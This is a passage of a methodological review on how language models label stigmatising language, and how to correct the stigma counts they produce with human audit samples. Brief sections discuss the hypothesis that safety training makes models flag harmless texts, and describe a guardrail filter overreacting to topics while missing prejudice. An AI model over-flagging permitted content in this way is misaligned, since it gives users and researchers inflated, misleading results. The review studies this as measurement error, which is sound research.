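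These tests compared the classifiers with the annotators' labels, so they don't show whether language models mistake negativity for stigma. Researchers could find out by checking whether, among the 383 texts without stigma, the ones that models flagged have more negative sentiment than the rest. This would take little work, since the scores and the flags already exist.

### Differences between conditions

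Claude Sonnet 4.6 overcounted stigma most for schizophrenia. Averaged over five prompts, it flagged 22.8 percentage points more of these texts than the annotators did, compared with 4.8 points for depression. The schizophrenia gap ranged from +19 to +33 points with the first four prompts and was −1 point with the fifth, which included the decision rule.

The set contains only 22 schizophrenia texts with stigma, but it has enough texts without stigma to say a bit more about false alarms. These counts are calculated from the published scores.

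| Condition | Texts without stigma | False alarms, bare question | False alarms, full prompt with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 56 | 31 (55%) | 11 (20%) |
| Borderline personality disorder | 60 | 30 (50%) | 14 (23%) |
| Alcoholism | 66 | 22 (33%) | 4 (6%) |
| Autism | 62 | 18 (29%) | 10 (16%) |
| ADHD | 64 | 14 (22%) | 7 (11%) |
| Depression | 75 | 12 (16%) | 1 (1%) |

Sonnet's error rates on schizophrenia and depression texts differ by too much to be due to chance, but the difference may come from the team's use of models to choose some of the texts. If more of the schizophrenia texts were chosen this way, they would be harder than the depression texts, and Sonnet would make more mistakes on them even if it treated the two conditions alike.

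Trained classifiers can have the same problem. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, compared hospital notes about gender-expansive patients (including transgender and nonbinary patients) with notes about other patients. Their detector's false-positive rates for the two groups differed by 15.8 percentage points. Using a separate cut-off for each group reduced the difference to 6.7 points and left overall accuracy at about 83%. Judging from the accuracy figures, the test set had 151 notes, of which perhaps 30 were harmless notes about gender-expansive patients, so the original difference amounts to only four or five notes.

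The annotators found stigma in 62% of the notes about gender-expansive patients and in 26% of the other notes. A model trained on those labels could learn to treat the group itself as a sign of stigma.

A prompted model could have learned a similar association in its general training. In *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025) tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,360 requests for advice. In one request, a family doctor asks whether to turn away a new patient who belongs to a stigmatised group. The models gave biased answers in 60% of cases about groups that people see as threatening, such as those with a criminal record, and in 11% of cases about groups defined by traits like old age. Their advice was more often biased against groups that people considered more dangerous (r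 = 0.65).

This shows that some models treat supposedly dangerous groups worse. It doesn't show that the same bias causes false alarms in labelling, and the bias could instead make models miss stigma. A model that associates schizophrenia with danger might treat the claim that people with schizophrenia are dangerous as fact and fail to flag it. Sonnet's false alarms fit better with a different association, that schizophrenia is heavily stigmatised and so a text about it probably contains stigma.

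The best way to test whether a condition's name causes false alarms would be to change the name and nothing else. If Sonnet flags a sentence about schizophrenia but not the same sentence about depression, and people label both versions as harmless, the name is causing the false alarm. People need to label both versions because they may have their own associations with the names. Baes and colleagues' annotators saw the name of the condition next to each text, and the team suggests repeating some of the labelling with the names hidden.

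### When the model was right

Some apparent false alarms are mistakes in the reference labels. Sethi and colleagues had an addiction specialist recheck 186 of them from the prompted Llama-3, and the specialist found stigma in 22 (12%). For the fine-tuned version, the figure was 10 of 93 (11%). The reference labels were usually right, but a hospital that treated every disagreement as a model error would have overlooked some real stigma.

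The study presents these cases as evidence that models can find stigmatising language that is not in the guideline. One of its two main examples, "drug-seeking behavior", is convincing, since the phrase casts doubt on a patient's reasons for asking for pain relief. The other, "alcoholic cirrhosis", is weaker evidence because it appears in 4,799 of the labelled notes and is third on the study's list of most frequent stigmatising terms.

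The 12% could be too high, because the specialist read the model's explanation before deciding, which may have made the model's answer more persuasive. It could also be too low, because the specialist reviewed only the false alarms, and the model and the reference could both have missed the same stigma in other notes.

The figure may not apply to other studies either. Sethi and colleagues automatically labelled notes as harmless if they contained no listed term, so many of them had not been read closely. In the mental health study, specialists read every text and discussed their disagreements. They could still have mislabelled some texts, but probably not because they overlooked a phrase.

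### What might explain the pattern

Shallow word cues explain several of the false alarms well, including the cannabis question and the classroom story, but they can't be the whole explanation. When Baes and colleagues added the decision rule to a prompt that already had a definition and examples, Sonnet's false alarms about schizophrenia fell from 32 to 11, while its correct flags fell only from 16 to 10. The texts were the same, so Sonnet must have been able to use more than shallow word cues once the prompt specified what to look for.

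Another possibility is that safety training teaches models to flag anything that might be harmful. Baes and colleagues suggest this for Gemini but say their experiments can't confirm it. Extra caution would explain why GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the texts, but not why Sonnet, given the bare question, missed 30 of the 87 stigmatising texts while raising 127 false alarms. It also doesn't fit Xavier and colleagues' results, in which two Llama chat models given no examples flagged at most 10% of the hospital notes, although about half contained stigma.

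There is some indirect evidence that safety tools react to topics. Gueorguieva and Caliskan also tested guardrail models, which are separate filters that screen what people send to a chatbot. Meta's Llama Guard marked only 44 of the 10,360 requests as hateful, although the requests were designed to draw out bias. Yet it classed a mention of someone having sex for money as a sex crime. Such a filter can overreact to a topic and also miss prejudice, which is roughly the combination of errors seen in stigma labelling. This is only a hint, because guardrail models are a different kind of model from the prompted models used to label stigma.

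A third possible explanation is that the models' concept of stigma only partly overlaps with the annotators'. A concept broader than the codebook's would explain the post about borderline personality disorder, but not the stigma that models missed. On shame and neglect by institutions, the models' concept looks narrower than the annotators'.

On current evidence, most of the disagreements probably arise because models respond to word cues and use a different concept of stigma from annotators. Annotators' mistakes probably explain a smaller share. The evidence that safety training contributes is weak, mainly because nobody has tested this directly.

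Researchers could separate these explanations by running the models again on edited texts and under changed conditions.

| Test | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Change "We need that shelter on our street" to "We don't need that shelter on our street" | Word cues: the model labels both "not in my backyard" |
| Run a model's versions from before and after safety training | Caution: the later version flags more harmless texts |
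| Have people label the texts under a narrow, a medium and a broad definition of stigma | A broader concept: the model's answers to a bare question match the broad labels best |
| Have new annotators relabel the texts without seeing any earlier label | Missed cases: they often side with the model |

The second test is the hardest to run. It requires a developer willing to share both versions of the model, and these must differ only in safety training, since other training also changes how a model follows instructions. The relabelling should include texts on which the model and the reference agreed, to catch stigma that both missed and to keep the new annotators from guessing that every text is disputed.

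## Whether model labels can show how common stigma is

Mistakes that several models share are a particular problem for estimating how common stigma is, because they push the estimates in the same direction. Karr and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label their whole corpus of about 50,000 texts on homelessness, and it labelled 28% of them as judging who deserves help. Human annotators gave that label to 1.4% of the texts in their sample. The corpus has proportionally more Reddit comments than the sample, which may explain some of the difference. But even on the sample, GPT-4.1's share was about 18 percentage points higher than the human annotators' share.

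### How a wrong total comes about

When asked a bare question, GPT-5.5 flagged 86% of the stigmatising texts in the test set by Baes and colleagues. It correctly left about 50% of the texts without stigma unflagged (its specificity). If both rates held in a corpus of 10,000 posts, of which 500 (5%) stigmatise, GPT-5.5 would flag 431 of those 500 and about 4,762 of the other 9,500. It would therefore flag 52% of the corpus, and about one flag in twelve would be correct.

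| Posts that stigmatise | Posts GPT-5.5 would flag | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 52% | 8% |
| 15% | 56% | 23% |
| 18.5% (as in the test set) | 57% | 28% |

Stigma could become 15 times as common, going from 1% to 15%, and the flagged share would rise by only about five points.

A model's count of stigmatising texts can also be right for one set of texts and wrong for another, even if its error rates don't change. With the full prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed nearly as many stigmatising texts in the test set as it wrongly flagged harmless ones, so its total was almost right. With the same error rates, it would flag 13% of a corpus in which only 5% of texts stigmatise, because a smaller share of the texts would be stigmatising ones it could miss and a larger share would be harmless ones it could wrongly flag.

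When stigma is rare, even a model with excellent specificity may overestimate how common it is. In Wisconsin, Sethi and colleagues' fine-tuned model flagged nearly three times as many notes as contained stigma.

### The standard correction

Medical screening has the same problem, since an imperfect test gives the wrong number of patients. The usual solution is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels from language models. Flags come from stigmatising texts that the model catches and harmless texts that it doesn't clear:

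flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + true share × (recall + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

On the test set, GPT-5.5 flagged 267 of 470 texts, or 56.8%. Its recall was 0.862 and its specificity 0.499, so the formula gives (0.568 + 0.499 − 1) / (0.862 + 0.499 − 1) = 0.067 / 0.361, or 18.5%. This must match the share the annotators found, because the error rates were calculated from the same texts.

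The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the share of stigmatising texts the model flags minus the share of harmless texts it flags. For GPT-5.5 it is 36 percentage points. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the rates. In the corpus where 5% of posts stigmatise, using a specificity of 0.53 instead of 0.499 would raise the estimate from 5% to 12.6%, and using 0.47 would lower it to an impossible −3%.

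Errors of that size are likely, because the test set's 383 harmless texts are only enough to measure specificity to within about 5 points. Across that range, the estimate for the corpus runs from below zero to about 17%. If the annotators had instead labelled 470 posts drawn at random from the corpus, without using a model, the margin of error would have been about 2 points.

The correction works much better with a more accurate model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. Its model for comparing comments had a recall of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. At those rates, a one-point error in specificity would change an estimate of 5% by about 1.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for GPT-5.5. The study also shows how to include the uncertainty in recall and specificity in the interval,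 using a bootstrap that redraws both along with the papers.

A model that flags almost nothing also provides little information about how common stigma is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined a model that checks the work of customer-facing AI agents, points out that a flagged share of zero puts no limit on the true share unless people have independently checked some cases. A very low flagged share is almost as uninformative. Xavier and colleagues' smallest Llama flagged only 1% of their hospital notes and had a J below 0.02, so each additional percentage point in the flagged share would move the corrected estimate by more than 50 points.

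### Error rates borrowed from other texts

The formula assumes that recall and specificity are the same in the new corpus as in the texts used to measure them. That is doubtful for the mental health test set, because the team added texts that were difficult for models, so ordinary posts are probably easier. If GPT-5.5's specificity on ordinary posts were 0.80, it would flag 23% of a corpus with 5% stigma, and the formula with the old specificity would give −74%, which is impossible. A smaller mismatch would be harder to notice. If the real specificity were 0.45, the estimate would be 18%, which is believable but more than three times the true share.

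Error rates differ between sources in the homelessness study. When at least three of the six models had to agree, they labelled 2.1% of the news texts "not in my backyard". None of those texts opposed a shelter, so specificity on news was about 98%. On Reddit the models overcounted the category by 10.9 percentage points, so specificity there was at most about 89%.

A city might measure specificity on news and use it to correct the Reddit total. The models flagged about 17% of the Reddit texts, and their recall over all sources was 0.59. With these figures, the formula would raise the estimate of opposition on Reddit from about 17% to 26%, further from the annotators' figure of about 6%.

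Comparisons can also be wrong if they apply one set of error rates to both sides. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied models that mark other models' exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when marking one model's answers and 0.38 when marking another's. A comparison on these questions that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the less accurate model higher. In a simulation with large differences of this kind, the corrected comparison was further off than the uncorrected one.

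A city might compare the weeks before and after a council vote. The vote could set off an argument full of questions about housing, and the six models' shared false alarms contained question marks far more often than the texts none of them flagged. A rise in false alarms after the vote could then look like growing opposition. Checking more old texts wouldn't solve this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about its own corrected comparison, whose interval ran from −15 to +20 points. A larger set of checked labels would narrow the interval, but the researchers would still have to assume that the error rates carried over.

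### Combining model labels with a random human sample

A safer approach is to let the model label every text, have people label a random sample of the same corpus, and use the sample to measure how far off the model's total is. Prediction-powered inference does this in one line:

true share ≈ model's share in the corpus + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model flags 1,200 of 10,000 posts, or 12%. People label 400 posts drawn at random, with this invented result:

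| | People: stigma | People: no stigma |
|---|---|---|
| Model: stigma | 18 | 32 |
| Model: no stigma | 4 | 346 |

In the sample, people found stigma in 22 posts (5.5%) and the model in 50 (12.5%). The estimate for the corpus is 12% + (5.5% − 12.5%) = 5.0%.

Its margin of error is about ±2.9 points, which is worse than the ±2.2 points from using the 400 human labels alone. The model makes so many false alarms that subtracting them adds noise. A refinement called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, therefore gives the model's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

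true share ≈ people's share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the corpus − model's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model's labels. The researchers choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval, here about 0.35. The estimate becomes 5.5% + 0.35 × (12% − 12.5%) = 5.3%, with a margin of about ±1.9 points. Using the model's 10,000 labels narrows the interval about as much as adding 130 human labels would.

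Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, reach nearly the same answer by another route, called design-based supervised learning. They first use the human labels to train a model that predicts what a person would say about each text. In this example it could simply learn that people find stigma in 36% of flagged posts (18 of 50) and 1.1% of the others (4 of 350). Each text then gets a corrected value:

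- If no person labelled the text, its value is the prediction.
- If a person did, its value is the prediction + (human label − prediction) / π, where π is the text's chance of being in the sample.

Here π is 400 / 10,000 = 0.04, so each human correction counts 25 times to account for the posts that nobody checked. The average of the corrected values is the estimated share, again about 5.3%. The researchers split the human-labelled texts into groups and predict each group from the others, so that no text's own label is used to predict it.

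The same values can also be the outcome in a regression, for example to test whether stigma is more common in some cities. This matters because small labeling errors can make such tests unreliable. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Neither method requires the model to be accurate or its error rates to match those from another dataset. But the texts that people label must be sampled from the corpus being studied, every text in that corpus must have a known, non-zero chance of selection, and the human labels must be correct. The last condition is the hardest to meet with stigma. Nakamura and colleagues object that such methods require a single correct label for every text, which some texts don't have.

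The methods also save few human labels when the model is poor. The proportion saved is at most the square of the correlation between the model's labels and people's. For GPT-5.5 with the bare question, in a corpus with 5% stigma, this limit is between 2% and 3%. It would be about half for a model with the recall and specificity of the one that compared reviewers' comments.

### How the choice of model can change a study's conclusion

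Researchers who want to compare groups must first choose a model and a prompt, and that choice can change how much stigma they find. Baes and colleagues tried 20 combinations of model and prompt on the 470 mental health texts, and the share of texts labeled as containing stigma ranged from 17% to 57%. A researcher who ran only one combination would not have seen this variation.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, using several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The tasks included hate speech but not stigma. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing positions than another's. They counted a conclusion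 as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

| Model | Wrong conclusions overall | Found a difference that wasn't there | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 35% | 30% | 34% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 42% | 31% | 44% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

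The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with a real difference and those without one. By this measure, the smallest Llama was hardly better than random labelling.

A researcher who wanted to find a statistically significant difference could do so for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, by choosing a suitable combination of model and prompt. With only the seven best models, this was still possible for 70%.

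These rates may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a result can count as wrong when the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06. Errors were most frequent near the 0.05 threshold, but many occurred far from it. The models are also old by now. On the other hand, the team removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and stigma researchers can't expect such clean data.

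*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) suggests that newer models haven't removed the risk. It finds that even leading models often disagree with each other, and argues that choosing a model means choosing a pattern of errors. Those errors distort comparisons when their rates differ between the groups being compared. With the bare question, for example, Sonnet flagged harmless texts about schizophrenia far more often than harmless texts about depression. If 5% of the texts about each condition contained stigma and Sonnet's recall were the same for both, it would flag 56% of the schizophrenia texts and 18% of the depression texts.

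Prompt wording also affects the results. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other versions. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which could have been chance.

Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. With 100 human labels and no model, researchers found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Two methods that correct for the model's bias, design-based supervised learning and a similar one, substantially reduced false differences but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance of errors.

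### How many texts people need to check

For a rare label, the precision of the estimated share depends mostly on how many positive texts the human-labelled sample contains. About 15 positives give a margin of error of half the estimated share, and about 60 give a quarter. The table shows how many randomly drawn texts people would have to label to find that many positives without help from a model.

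| True share | Texts for a margin of half the share | Texts for a margin of a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 (±10 points) | 250 (±5 points) |
| 5% | 290 (±2.5 points) | 1,170 (±1.25 points) |
| 2.5% | 600 (±1.25 points) | 2,400 (±0.6 points) |
| 0.72%, as in the Wisconsin notes | 2,120 (±0.36 points) | 8,480 (±0.18 points) |

A model's flags can make an estimate from human labels more precise. In the invented corpus of 10,000 posts, people could label 200 of the 1,200 flagged posts and 200 of the 8,800 others, then weight the two groups by their sizes. The total would still be 400 labels, but the margin of error would fall from ±1.9 to about ±1.5 points. People still need to check unflagged posts, because each stigmatising post found in the unflagged sample represents 44 in the corpus.

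A team that wants to publish a count could proceed as follows:

1. Define the corpus, the codebook, the number of annotators per text and the rule for combining their votes.
2. Try out models and prompts on separate texts. Then write down the final model, prompt and settings, and how the team will calculate the result. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried.
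3. Run the model on the whole corpus and save the labels.
4. Draw the audit sample at random, recording each text's chance of selection. The annotators should not see the model's labels.
5. Publish the corrected share with its interval, next to the estimate from the human labels alone. A large difference between the two is a reason to look for a mistake.
6. Repeat the audit whenever the model, prompt, codebook or source changes.

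*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that the owner of a closed model can change it without notice, so regular audits are also necessary when nothing seems to have changed.

### The plan for South Bend

Karr and colleagues' audit plan for the non-profits in South Bend includes several of these steps. People would label about 200 texts in each round, spread over cities and sources. The partners would repeat the audit after any change to the model, prompt or categories, and at least every three months if the labels feed a public dashboard. They would also cap the prevalence gap before starting a public campaign, although the plan doesn't specify a limit. The partners would use the labels only to follow trends, and the plan rules out automatic enforcement.

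The schedule is sensible, but the sample is too small to show most trends. For a category with a 5% share, 200 texts would contain about 10 positives. The margin of error would be about 3 points rather than the 5 given in the plan, for a range of roughly 3% to 9%. If opposition doubled from 5% to 10% between two audits, a standard comparison of the two human-labelled samples would detect the change only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 430 texts per audit.

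The plan also needs weights, because the labelled sample contains at most 50 texts per city and source, while Reddit supplies 69% of the corpus. Weighting each source by its share of the corpus would raise the rate of "not in my backyard" in the human labels alone from 2.5% to a little over 4%. An audit that sampled cities and sources in the same way would also need weights.

For the rarest categories, such as racism, the team plans to check all available positives in the sample and a matching set of negatives. This can show what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but not how common racism is, because the team decides how many negatives to include. If the model is used to select the positives, the check will also leave out most of the cases the model missed. To estimate how common racism is, the team would need to draw the negatives at random and record their chance of selection.

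### When to correct a count and when to leave it to people

A corrected count is good enough when every value in its interval would lead to the same decision. A city can find out whether opposition is closer to 5% or 20% of local posts by auditing a few hundred texts, and a reasonably accurate model will narrow the interval further. To detect a rise from 2.5% to 4%, the city needs well over a thousand labelled texts per round, unless its model is much better than those tested so far.

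People should do all the labelling when the corpus is small enough to read, or when the model's labels hardly narrow the interval. They should also do it when nobody can draw a random sample of the texts, for example when a hospital will share only notes found by a keyword search. The result then describes only those notes, not all of the hospital's records.

More human labels won't produce a single reliable share if annotators disagree about what they are counting, as with "not in my backyard". A correction based on those labels can only reproduce the share given by the team's chosen voting rule. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead, using disagreement between several models to estimate the ambiguity. That would take little work, but models that share a mistake agree with each other, so the range could be too narrow. A team could instead publish the share under each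 voting rule and improve the codebook before the next audit. At a minute per text, having three annotators each label 600 texts would take 30 hours of work in total.
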